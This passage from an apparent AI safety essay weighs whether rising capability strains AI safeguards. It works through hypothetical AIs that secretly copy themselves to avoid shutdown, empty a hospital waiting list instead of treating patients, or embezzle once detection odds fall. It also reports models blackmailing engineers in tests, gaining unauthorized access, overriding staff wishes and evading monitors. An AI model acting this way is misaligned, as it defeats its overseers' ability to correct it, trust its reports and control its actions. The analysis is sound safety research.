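But finding out that an assumption is false is different from acting on it. A night watchman who discovers that a window doesn't lock will probably report it. An aligned AI that discovers a flaw in its own safeguards could do the same, and its designers would benefit from what it learned. In FAR.AI's terms, learning increases a system's ability to exploit a safeguard without changing its incentive to do so. The post shows that a designer with a false assumption has reason to wish the AI knew less, but it doesn't show that the AI will exploit what it knows.

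The argument is stronger for safeguards that depend on the model not knowing something. If a developer deletes every recipe for a poison from the training data and a later model can derive the recipe from ordinary chemistry, the safeguard has failed, even though the model has done nothing wrong. Anyone who gets past the model's refusals can now obtain the recipe. Tests can also depend on what a model doesn't know. Since DeepSeek v4 Pro's gaming depended on its beliefs about oversight, a test that a model recognizes may show only how it behaves when it thinks someone is checking. Such safeguards weaken as a model gets better at working things out, whatever its goals are.

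### Reasons to avoid shutdown

A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, has plenty of money and computing power, and meets no interference. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same subgoals. An AI could therefore resist shutdown without disliking the people trying to shut it down.

Suppose an AI has the single goal of discovering antibiotics. It expects to find ten more if it keeps running and none if it stops, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off. It could secretly copy itself to another computer. If the copy would survive with probability *q*, and making it would cost as much effort as finding *c* antibiotics, the AI expects to gain

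0.2 × *q* × 10 − *c*.

For a weak system, *q* might be 1% and *c* might be 1, which gives a loss of 0.98, so it keeps working and doesn't make the copy. For a stronger system with the same goal, *q* might be 90% and *c* might be 0.1, which gives a gain of 1.7. A stronger AI would also expect to find more antibiotics, so it would have more to lose from shutdown. Such an AI is misaligned by the time it makes the copy, since its designers didn't intend this. That can happen even if their only mistake was to ask for antibiotics and leave everything else out.

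In the discussion of Turner's posts, one commenter objected that real planners would not always choose the option that looks best. The commenter argued that because planners' estimates are uncertain, they do better to choose at random, with higher probabilities for options that look better. Dai replied that this changes little when one option looks much better than the other. Under the usual formula for such choices, a planner picks an option that looks better by 10 units about 22,000 times as often as the alternative.

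How much an AI loses by stopping depends on its goal. An assistant whose only goal is to book a table for tonight has almost nothing to gain from running tomorrow. An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it, because their decision is evidence of what they want. Suppose it is 60% sure that people would approve of a plan, which is worth 10 if they do and −20 if they don't. Acting without them is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If they can stop the plan when they disapprove, the average rises to 6, so the AI itself gains 8 from having an off switch.

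This protection weakens as the AI learns. When it is 99.9% sure, the off switch is worth only 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, and the loss from a slight delay could exceed that. If the AI is right, overriding people does little harm in this example. The danger is an AI that is confident but wrong because the possibilities it considered never included what people want. Uncertainty about human wishes therefore also provides a safety margin, and a system that gathers evidence efficiently will lose it sooner.

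### Planning, training and capability

The four kinds of pressure apply to different systems and respond differently to capability.

| Source of pressure | Needs a planner? | In any trained model? | What greater capability does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that fool the system's own evaluation | Yes, inside the model or around it | No | Widens the search, but may also improve the evaluation |
| Training that reinforces flaws | No | Yes, though weakest in models that only imitate | Makes more exploits available, but also makes honest success more common |
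| Learning that an assumption is false | No | Yes | Exposes more false assumptions, which is harmful by itself only where a safeguard relies on ignorance |
| Subgoals such as avoiding shutdown | Yes, with a goal that outlasts the current task | No | Makes resistance cheaper and more likely to succeed |

Capability has the most mixed effect on training. In the example with silent shortcuts, honest attempts earned only 0.4, so shortcuts had a large advantage. If a more capable model earned 0.95 for honest work and everything else stayed the same, silent shortcuts would make up 3% of its attempts after five rounds instead of 59%. The smaller test gaps that Zhao and colleagues saw in more capable models fit this pattern.

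The advantage returns when the tasks get harder. A model that scores 0.95 on this year's tasks may score 0.4 on next year's, and developers have little reason to keep training a model on tasks it has already mastered. How fast flaws spread in training therefore depends partly on how hard the tasks are for the model and how many of them have a shortcut the model can now find.

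## The reply that only a misaligned system pushes back

All of these pressures start from a design mistake, such as a reward that reinforces silent shortcuts or a goal that mentions only antibiotics. Defenders of the conditional reply conclude that designers should correct the mistake instead of strengthening the safeguards.

### Versions of the reply

The person who asked in 2023 where adversarial pressure would come from gave the shortest version of this reply. Imagining a system that tries to break its own safety properties, they wrote, "conditions on having designed a system that is not safe". If an AI wants to get around its safeguards, its designers have already made a massive mistake somewhere else. They accepted that ChatGPT's refusals must withstand attack, because some of its 100 million users were deliberately trying to break them. But nobody attacks an AI's intentions in that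 way while its designers are shaping them.

Paul Christiano turned the idea into a plan. He wanted to build weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them into a more capable system without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat. A critic objected that even people who work for others feel some pressure to serve themselves. Christiano answered that humans bring their evolutionary history to the job, which makes them a poor guide to designed agents. He also named pressures his plan would have to deal with, including competition between the people involved and ideas that spread because they are good at spreading. The critic did not think he had dealt with them.

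Quintin Pope made a version of this reply in 2023 by comparing alignment training with computer security. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and change their methods. Pope argued that a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time would hold up much better, because gradient descent does not adapt to defeat the method the next time a developer uses it. He considered such a method very close to a full solution, and thought developers could get closer still by training several models and having them check one another.

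Pope thought that values could be good without being unbreakable. He argued that enough pain, hunger or exhaustion would make anyone act badly, and that this does not mean everyone has bad values. He asked readers to imagine a genie's 30,000-word book, perfectly optimized to convince them that it contained the solution to alignment. He thought the book would probably fool them, but that people get by because they don't go looking for such books. He considered the important question to be whether a system moves towards or away from the inputs that would corrupt it.

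Pope tried this on GPT-4 with a hospital scenario about avoiding manipulative inputs. The model almost always said it would alert staff, and it switched off the cameras in about half of the runs in which it accepted that it controlled them. This is weak evidence, because a model can describe sensible conduct in a story and behave differently in real use. Pope claimed only that GPT-4 arguably had a weak version of the preference.

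In the replies to *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Rohin Shah gave a version of this argument that requires more of developers. There may be no adversary working against their safeguards at first, but a single chance failure could produce one, so he wanted very low failure rates.

Shah also described ways in which the adversary might never appear. People may become more capable along with their AI systems, as they did with the internet, so that no system becomes far more capable than they are. Or developers may align a system slightly cleverer than people, which then helps them design the next one, and so on. He added that all this assumed that capability would rise continuously, and that a sudden jump would make him much less optimistic.

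### An AI that thinks back

One commenter told Pope that he had left out the most important participant, the AI itself. Ordinary software does not react to its designers, but in computer security an adversary does. The commenter said that the whole point of AI is that the system thinks, and added, "The call is coming from inside the house!" If a training method works because the AI isn't thinking about it, why expect it to work on an AI that is?

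Pope replied that the laws governing training do not reason against developers, but a misaligned AI would, and its developers would then need to think like security experts. The commenter accepted both points and agreed that training only pushes a number up. A third person remarked that harmless laws of training could still produce harmful minds.

The two agreed about what happens once a misaligned AI exists but disagreed about how often training produces one. The commenter thought most combinations of training data and scoring rule would fail to produce an aligned AI. Pope thought researchers had made enormous progress, mostly by starting from models that had already learned from text what people usually mean. He cited an experiment on RoBERTa, an early language model, in which a more capable model was easier to steer. After a little pretraining, it learned shortcuts from a limited set of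 examples, but after more pretraining it learned the intended linguistic rule from the same kind of examples.

They also argued about evolution, which Yudkowsky often uses to argue that training can miss its target. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but they ended up wanting ice cream. Pope answered that evolution shaped the human reward system, not people's tastes. Each person learns to like ice cream because eating it is rewarding, so the lesson for AI is to avoid rewarding bad actions. The commenter asked whether this amounted to telling developers to use the true reward function, which nobody knows how to write down.

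A correct reward may not be enough either, because a model trained with one can behave as intended in training and differently elsewhere. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses this problem, called goal misgeneralization, and warns that little is known about how a long series of training stages shapes a model's final values.

The commenter and Pope disagreed most sharply about new abilities. The commenter doubted that the training that keeps a chatbot from offending users would also keep a protein-designing model from accidentally killing patients. Pope expected new abilities to bring "ordinary engineering challenges" that developers could solve by adapting their existing methods, as they had before.

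One of Pope's arguments counts against him here. Yudkowsky had said it would be hard to get an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope answered that training instils a tendency roughly as well as the available data demonstrate it. Nobody has copied a strawberry, but there are many examples of people following instructions and doing research, so he would train on those and supervise the strawberry project step by step. The commenter replied that the example was meant to test whether an AI is safe when it has to do new science.

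If Pope is right about data, alignment is strongest where people have left many examples. A more capable AI does more work that nobody has done before, where there are few or no examples. Its training may therefore fail more often there, even though nothing is trying to defeat the training.

### How far Yudkowsky agrees

The Arbital article *Non-adversarial principle* turns Yudkowsky's partial agreement with the conditional reply into a design rule. If an AI has an off switch, the designer should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only later whether the switch needs guards. If an AI isn't ready for the internet, the designer should aim for one that would do nothing there even if it got access.

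The designer may still keep the AI off the internet, but only as a fallback. A nuclear plant has a concrete containment shell, but no operator would accept a meltdown just because the shell will contain it. Similarly, if an AI tries to escape, its designers should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions failed, even if the barrier stopped it.

So far this is the conditional reply. But Arbital also explains why the principle is hard to carry out, using an AI that fetches coffee and has a shutdown button. The AI can't fetch coffee once it is off, and each obvious repair moves the conflict somewhere else:

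- If the designers make the AI want the button to exist, it wants nobody to press it.
- If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want that, it wants people not to want it.
- If they make it want to shut down after the button is pressed, it wants to build a second agent first, so that the coffee still arrives.
- If they try to keep it from thinking about the button, they have to stop it from noticing a real object that helps to explain the world.

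The AI has no hostile goal in any of these cases. Its goal left something out, so one could call it already misaligned, but the designers had tried to include the missing part.

The *omni test*, a thought experiment about an AI with unlimited knowledge and power, sets a strict standard for the condition in the reply. But in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky (2016) allowed the AI to pass by noticing that something strange has happened and suspending itself until its operators have looked, without having to use that power well.

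A commenter on *AI safety mindset* thought the comparison with security conflated two problems. In the first, designers optimize a system for some measure and dislike what they get when it scores well. In the second, they optimize for one thing and get an AI that pursues something else. The commenter found it sensible to assume that an optimizer might do its job extremely well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent might produce a malicious superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the second problem happens by default. A system trained to play Go first learns to pursue something related to Go, and it takes more work to get that goal close enough to winning. He thought the comparison with security applied because a capable system might pretend to have the intended goal.

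Shah and Yudkowsky both want to avoid building an adversary, but they disagree about how much protection developers can build in case they create one anyway. Shah thought a design that could withstand unexpected jumps in capability would be better, other things being equal, but that it would take more time and effort than developers might have.

### Aligned at one capability and not at the next

The conditional reply relies on the phrase "already misaligned", which makes misalignment sound like a fixed property that an AI has or lacks from the start. Whether it is fixed depends on how an AI's aims combine with its capabilities.

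Suppose three hospitals each use an AI to manage a waiting list of 1,000 patients. The first AI wants patients treated sooner, as its designers intended. The second wants the list to be short, which in training always meant treating patients sooner. The third wants to divert the hospital's money to buy computing power for itself, but does its job because it would be caught if it tried. All three then receive the same two upgrades.

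| What the AI can do | Wants patients treated | Wants a short list | Wants the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange appointments | Rearranges them | Rearranges them | Rearranges them |
| Also find a rule for removing patients who miss one call | Rearranges them | Removes patients | Rearranges them |
| Also move money with a 95% chance of escaping notice | Rearranges them | Removes patients | Takes the money |

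At the first level, no test of behaviour could tell the three AIs apart. The second starts to behave differently when it discovers that it can call patients during working hours and remove those who don't answer, which shortens the list without treating anybody. The third does so when it expects to gain from committing a crime. If it values the money at 10 and being caught at −90, it expects to lose 40 when its chance of escaping notice is 50%, and to gain 5 when the chance is 95%. It behaves perfectly until the chance passes 90%.

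Whether the second AI was misaligned at the start depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that the AI makes acceptable choices from *A*(*c*), the set of options that a system of its present capability *c* can find, then the second AI was aligned at first and stopped being aligned when it improved, though its aim never changed. On this definition the conditional reply is false, because an aligned system became a source of pressure just by becoming more capable.

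If "aligned" means that an AI would make acceptable choices at every capability, the second AI was misaligned all along and the reply is true. But it is then true almost by definition, and nobody can confirm that an AI meets this condition by testing a weak version of it. The person who asked the 2023 question seems to have had this stricter definition in mind, since they said that an AI that is safe only because it is weak will not stay safe as it grows. According to one answer to the question, if designers can show that no system could satisfy their scheme while trying to harm them, they have already solved the problem of adversarial robustness. It is the scheme for producing aims that has to be robust, so the designers have to consider every way that scheme could go wrong.

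The third AI is more dangerous than the second because it gives no warning. At first, the second has no reason to hide what it did. It reports a list of 600 as a success, angry patients complain, and the hospital corrects it. If capability rises in small steps, the hospital will see a small version of the problem before a large one, which is why Shah's optimism depends on a continuous rise.

If the second AI were capable enough, though, it might see that putting the patients back would lengthen the list, and then it too would have a reason to mislead the staff. A slightly wrong idea of a good result could therefore lead it to resist correction. Whether this happens depends on whether it also wants to be corrected, a property researchers call corrigibility.

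Whether greater capability helps also depends on the kind of mistake the AI made. If the AI wants what the hospital wants but believes that is a short list, greater capability helps, because a cleverer AI will read the complaints and change its mind. If it wants the short list itself, greater capability does not help, because the AI can understand what the hospital meant without caring about it. Shah expects that AI systems will easily learn basic constraints, such as that people don't want to die, and that designers have a fairly large target to hit. He may be right, but both kinds of mistake can produce the same behaviour in training.

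Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, builds this problem into his plan. He calls a situation a "dangerous input" if the AI could really succeed in going rogue there, and he wants the AI's motives to keep it from doing so even then. The first of the plan's four steps is to make the AI follow instructions on safe inputs. For the hospital's third AI, every situation before the last upgrade was a safe input, so its good record there was worth very little as evidence.

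### What 99% promises

Pope's 99% can be tested with simple arithmetic. Suppose ten companies each train one new model a year with his method. In five years they use it 50 times. If the results are independent, the chance that all 50 models have good values is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

| Times the method is used | All succeed, if each has a 99% chance | All succeed, if each has a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|
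| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

No adversary is involved, and the method is equally reliable on every use. For a 99% chance that all 50 uses succeed, each use can have at most about a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing.

Pope's suggestion that models check one another is a partial answer. If a company trains three models independently and acts only on what at least two of them accept, bad models win the vote about 0.03% of the time. Over 50 rounds the risk is about 1.5%, compared with 39% without the vote. The vote does little if the three models share a flaw, as they may if the company trained them on the same data. But if the 1% is the chance that the method is wrong altogether, the 50 uses succeed or fail together, and the chance that all succeed stays at 99%. So whether failures are fully independent or fully shared, the chance of success with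 a 99% method can be much higher than 61%, provided the developers use the vote when failures are independent.

The weaker assumption is that the failure rate stays at 1%. Pope bases it on the claim that nothing in training adapts to defeat the method. That rules out one cause of a rising failure rate, but the rate depends on the model as well as the method, so it can also rise as developers change the model.

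Suppose a company builds six models in a row, each more capable than the last. With a constant failure rate of 1%, the chance that all six turn out well is 94%. If the rate halves each time because more capable models understand people better, the chance is 98%. If it doubles each time because more capable models face more situations unlike their training, the rate reaches 32% for the last model, and the chance that all six turn out well is only 49%. The RoBERTa experiment gives some support to the falling rate, and the hospital example shows how the rate could rise. Pope's argument about attackers does not help decide between a falling rate and a rising one.

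### When a chance failure becomes an adversary

Shah's version deals better with cases where the method does fail. An ordinary defect doesn't change after an inspector misses it. Suppose a batch contains 10 cracked bolts and each inspection finds 90% of the cracked bolts still there. If the inspections are independent, an average of one cracked bolt remains after the first inspection and 0.01 after the third.

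Now suppose the 10 defects are AI systems with bad aims. The first inspection again leaves one. If that system can recognize an inspection and behaves well during it, the second and third inspections will miss it. The designers would then underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of 100, even though the first inspection was as good as they thought.

Pope grants that a severe enough failure of alignment would create an adversary, but he argues that the misaligned AI "does not reach out from the space of possible failures" to interfere with research done before it exists. This is right about the training method and the first inspection, but it does not cover later safeguards, such as further tests and monitoring, because the system they inspect may already be an adversary.

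Shah's point therefore restores part of the growing-load argument, for a different reason. Even if capability doesn't make the first failure more likely, it makes a misaligned system that gets past the first check better at recognizing inspections, so later checks add less than their measured success rates suggest. How much this matters depends on how many failures get through the first check and whether developers can test in ways the system can't recognize. It also depends on whether the misaligned system is like the hospital's second AI, which would probably be caught, or like the third.

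### Whether trained values carry over

The most useful evidence on the conditional reply comes from training models to behave well in some situations and testing them in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why older Claude models sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Their explanation describes a fairly clear case of alignment that was good enough for one kind of system but not for the next. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model did not use tools. That had worked for models that people mainly talked to. When a model that could read a company's email and act on it received the same kind of training, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including how AIs behave in science fiction. In one test it misbehaved more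 when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers concluded that their training had gaps but had not accidentally rewarded blackmail.

They then tried to close the gaps, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged the results over three kinds of temptation: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

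| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusing similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing similar temptations, with better reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with better reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, the model was trained on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations very similar to those in the test, and it still gave in about two-thirds as often as before. It gave in much less often when the examples included reasoning about ethics. Examples of it advising a person with a dilemma worked as well with far less text, although in the test the model faced the dilemma itself.

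The advice worked only if Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step of the procedure, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

The researchers also ran a broader automated audit that covered situations unlike the test. Training on imitations of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in those situations, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on imitations of the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

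This finding complicates Pope's contrast between security and training. Once the company trained on something close to the test, the test stopped being a good measure of the model's general conduct, even though there was no attacker and gradient descent is not an adversary. A developer who repeatedly trains away whatever the latest test finds can make the test unreliable, much as attackers can make a filter ineffective. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason.

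Their better methods are evidence for the conditional reply. Besides training models on advice, they used documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and the best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. If designers can teach values that carry over to situations they didn't anticipate, good design can remove load from filters and monitors.

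It is less certain how far the values carry over. The experiments used small and medium-sized models. Anthropic has used the methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. They also do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to game its rewards if its training tasks encourage that.

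Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who leads the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside its models, was less encouraging. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was summarising experience at the company, not reporting an experiment. His account is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the most obvious kind of training also failed to generalise, but it suggests that the successes are not yet typical.

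Events in the summer of 2026 point the same way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet, where it took a series of unauthorized actions. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests. It blamed failures in its own security procedures, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

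Both faults had appeared in the company's earlier reports on its models. The incidents show that the faults needed for pressure are present in models that people use every day. A defender of the conditional reply can fairly say that the incidents are not evidence of what an aligned AI would do, because these models were already misaligned and the safeguards were off. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. The two judgements are consistent if "pretty well" refers to the situations that current models encounter.

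### Where the load goes

The conditional reply refutes the claim that capability creates pressure by itself. The hospital AI that wanted patients treated went through two upgrades without putting pressure on any rule. Its designers did not need to strengthen the rules each time, and a more capable AI would have been better for the patients. Pope is also right that developers looking for a training method are not in an arms race with the training process, so using a method successfully ten times does not show an attacker how to defeat it.

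Even if only a misaligned system pushes back, the designers' work still depends on how capable the system is. The load shifts from the barriers around the AI to the training that gives the AI its aims, and to the evidence that those aims are sound. A more capable AI finds more options that the designers didn't think of, so it makes more of its choices in situations unlike its training and tests, and its values must generalize further. If its values are right, it will handle those situations without trouble, but the designers must either know in advance that they are right or find out when the AI faces those situations.

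The evidence may also become harder to collect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both changes can occur in a model with good aims. An aligned model that doesn't write out its reasoning is harmless, but its developers have lost one way to tell it from a misaligned one.

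Some of the load does not come from the AI, so the reply does not remove it. As Pope says, users will keep attacking an aligned chatbot's refusals, and a search procedure outside the model can still keep a fake compiler because it scores well. An AI with good aims can also misjudge a plan and carry it out in good faith.

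## Why more capable systems may need lower failure rates anyway

When an AI with good aims misjudges a plan, it does little harm if it can only give advice, because a person still has to act on it. The same misjudgement does more harm if the AI can delete files or spend money. This is the stakes reading of the growing-load argument, and it doesn't assume that the system is misaligned.

### Expected harm

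The expected harm over some period is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = *p* × *N* × *H*.

Here *p* is the chance that an action fails harmfully, *N* is the number of actions in the period, and *H* is the average harm per harmful failure.

Suppose a company's AI agent manages its customer records. The agent takes 100,000 actions a month that nobody checks. One in 100,000 goes wrong, and a typical mistake costs $5,000 to fix. The company then gives the agent longer tasks, then more tasks, then more access, while the failure rate stays the same.

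| Change, added to those above | Unchecked actions a month | Failures a month | Cost of each | Expected monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Tasks twice as long | 200,000 | 2 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Three times as many tasks | 600,000 | 6 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Live records instead of a copy | 600,000 | 6 | $50,000 | $300,000 |

The agent is as reliable at the end as at the start, but the expected cost is 60 times higher. To bring that cost back to $5,000, the company would need a failure rate of one in six million.

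Anthropic estimates catastrophic risk in a similar way. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic multiplies three factors for each of several kinds of misalignment: roughly, how likely that kind is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the company is to fail to stop it. The first factor is high for the kinds Anthropic has already seen in its models, so its case that the risk is low depends on the other two.

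### A tenfold fall every year

Nobody publishes a count of the actions that AI systems take unchecked, but there are good measurements of how long a task they can complete. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

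The next step relies on the unmeasured assumption that the number of unchecked actions grows in proportion to the time horizon. For the agent with the customer records, this assumption gives these figures.

| Years from now | Unchecked actions a month | Failures a month at a constant rate | Rate that keeps failures at one a month | Faultless test actions needed to show that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
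| 0 | 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 1 million | 10 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 2 | 10 million | 100 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 3 | 100 million | 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

So the failure rate has to fall tenfold a year to keep the number of failures constant, and faster if each failure does more harm. The last column uses a standard rule of thumb that about 3/*p* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*. By that rule, if all of Anthropic's roughly 4,100 audit sessions with Mythos 5.1 had gone perfectly, they would have shown only that fewer than about one such session in 1,400 goes wrong. Sessions designed to provoke failures do find them faster than ordinary use would, though.

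The assumption that unchecked actions grow at the same rate as the time horizon could be wrong in either direction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI works alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person, largely because they take fewer actions, so unchecked actions may grow more slowly than the horizon. They may also grow faster, because the horizon describes the length of one task and people can start any number of them.

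Few people would leave an AI alone with work that it gets wrong half the time, so the horizon at a much higher success rate is probably the one that matters. METR does not measure a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, all of them very short. But it finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher success rates. If METR is right, the tasks that people can safely hand over are much shorter than the 50% horizon suggests, but they lengthen about as fast.

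The tenfold growth is fairly well supported. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people take, including people who failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold a year. The check could not account for the possibility that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the figures.

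How long the growth will last is much less certain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so fast progress on short tasks is weak evidence of fast progress on long ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that growth was about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Growth was still about tenfold a year in November 2026. At the pre-2024 pace, the failure rate would have to fall threefold a year.

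### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

Developers have begun to describe this effect in their own models. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model "on essentially every dimension we can measure, the best-aligned model" it had released. It added that the model probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date".

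Anthropic explained this by comparing the AI to a mountain guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs in remoter places. Anthropic gave three reasons for the AI case. A more capable model does more damage when it acts wrongly, which raises *H*. People give it more independence and access, which raises both *N* and *H*. It also tends to solve problems in ways an ordinary user would not expect, so a casual check catches less.

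The incidents behind this judgement mostly involved a model trying too hard to finish a job. A researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation that was no longer useful. The model stopped every similar evaluation on the server, including those of other staff, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another early version was preparing code for an employee and posted it on a public website, which the employee had not wanted. A chatbot with the same poor judgement could have recommended these actions but not taken them.

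The model ignored a warning in one case and a user's wishes in the other, so these are not the honest mistakes that the stakes reading starts from. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate assessment of the same model, leaves honest mistakes out of its threat model. It puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also reports errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which the company considered tolerable for Mythos Preview but not for more capable successors.

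A smaller model fits the pattern too. In June 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Sonnet 5 as very low "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The next change is harder to interpret. By September, Anthropic was rating the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low, but it attributed this to greater uncertainty after its models' misconduct in cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5.1, the model it was releasing, also did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 in the company's automated audit, though better than Mythos 5. All these ratings are Anthropic's judgements of its own products, and none of them separates the effect of wider use from the effect of worse conduct.

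### Repairing as fast as the stakes rise

A rising standard is a problem only if developers fail to keep up with it. In a 2025 debate with Evan Hubinger, one commenter argued that they will keep up, because they can learn from failures as engineers learn from a fallen bridge. The commenter's example was "Mecha-Hitler", the name that xAI's chatbot Grok gave itself in July 2025 while praising Hitler. In the commenter's view, developers can fail many times, learn what not to do, and use each well-behaved model to help align the next. The computer scientist Boaz Barak took the same view in the discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and expected real-world failures to give warning well before a catastrophe.

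The harm calculation shows how much margin developers would have to restore with each model. If every round of repairs removes the same share of the remaining failures, the failure rate falls exponentially, just as the number of actions grows exponentially.

| Rounds of repair a year | Cut needed each round if actions grow tenfold a year | Cut needed if they grow threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 67% |
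| 2 | 68% | 42% |
| 4 | 44% | 24% |
| 6 | 32% | 17% |

A developer who improves a model every two months has to remove about a third of the failures each time, which sounds achievable, while one who improves it once a year has to remove nine in ten. Frequent small releases therefore help, as Barak and the commenter both assume.

Hubinger replied that progress is smooth but exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. Another participant objected that this depends on the units, since the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line. That objection is fair for intelligence, which has no natural unit, but not for the number of actions, because ten times as many actions at the same failure rate cause ten times as many failures.

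Developers can learn from failures only if they can see them, survive them and encounter them often enough. Mythos Preview is a fairly good example of all three. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in its own use of the model, changed the training several times in response, and found none of the severe kind in the final version. But the company had not known how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. Its automated tests could not imitate the long sessions on networked computers where the failures occurred, so the failures were visible only in use. They were survivable because the damage was limited to things like lost evaluation runs.

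Whether misconduct is noticed depends on the model as well as on the monitoring. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August risk report relies heavily on the claim that models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. If that is true, observing no misconduct is evidence that there is little of it. Anthropic also expects a model that tries something harmful to try it several times. If monitoring has a 30% chance of catching any one attempt, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts. A more capable model might need only one attempt. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the best models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which it regards as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

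In the discussion with Barak, another participant described how deception could prevent developers from learning gradually. Deceptive AI systems might become able to fool their developers reliably at a much lower level of capability than they would need to take over. Developers could then study such systems only before they could deceive reliably, and would have to hope that what they learned still applied to systems capable of taking over. Barak agreed that scheming is among the hardest things to study, but thought that work on current models would still yield useful insights.

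Whether failures are survivable depends on how their size is distributed. Barak expected that if things went badly, the harm would climb exponentially over time, giving many warnings. Simple arithmetic supports him if failures ten times as costly are ten times as rare, at every size. Ten times as many failures will then typically include one ten times as costly as the worst so far, so the worst case grows in proportion to use. A participant objected that current methods make severe failures less likely without limiting how severe they can be. If so, the next large failure could be a thousand times worse than the last, with none in between. Hubinger worried about this kind of failure. A misaligned model might not be able to do much damage itself, but if its developers use it to help design its successor, it could pass its aims on. The developers would then face an adversary, and later repairs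 might not correct it.

If the failure rate falls as fast as use grows, the company with the customer records still sees one ordinary failure a month and can learn from each. Rare, severe failures are harder to learn from, because a developer may see no example until one does serious harm. For those, it has to rely on what it learned from earlier models, which helps only if the new model resembles them. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was further ahead of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, than earlier models had been of theirs, so it gave its experience with past models less weight than before.

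## What tests of current models show

How well experience with one model applies to the next depends partly on whether stronger models exploit the same weaknesses more often. Researchers can test this by giving models of different strength the same flawed objective and counting how often each exploits the flaw.

### What each side predicts

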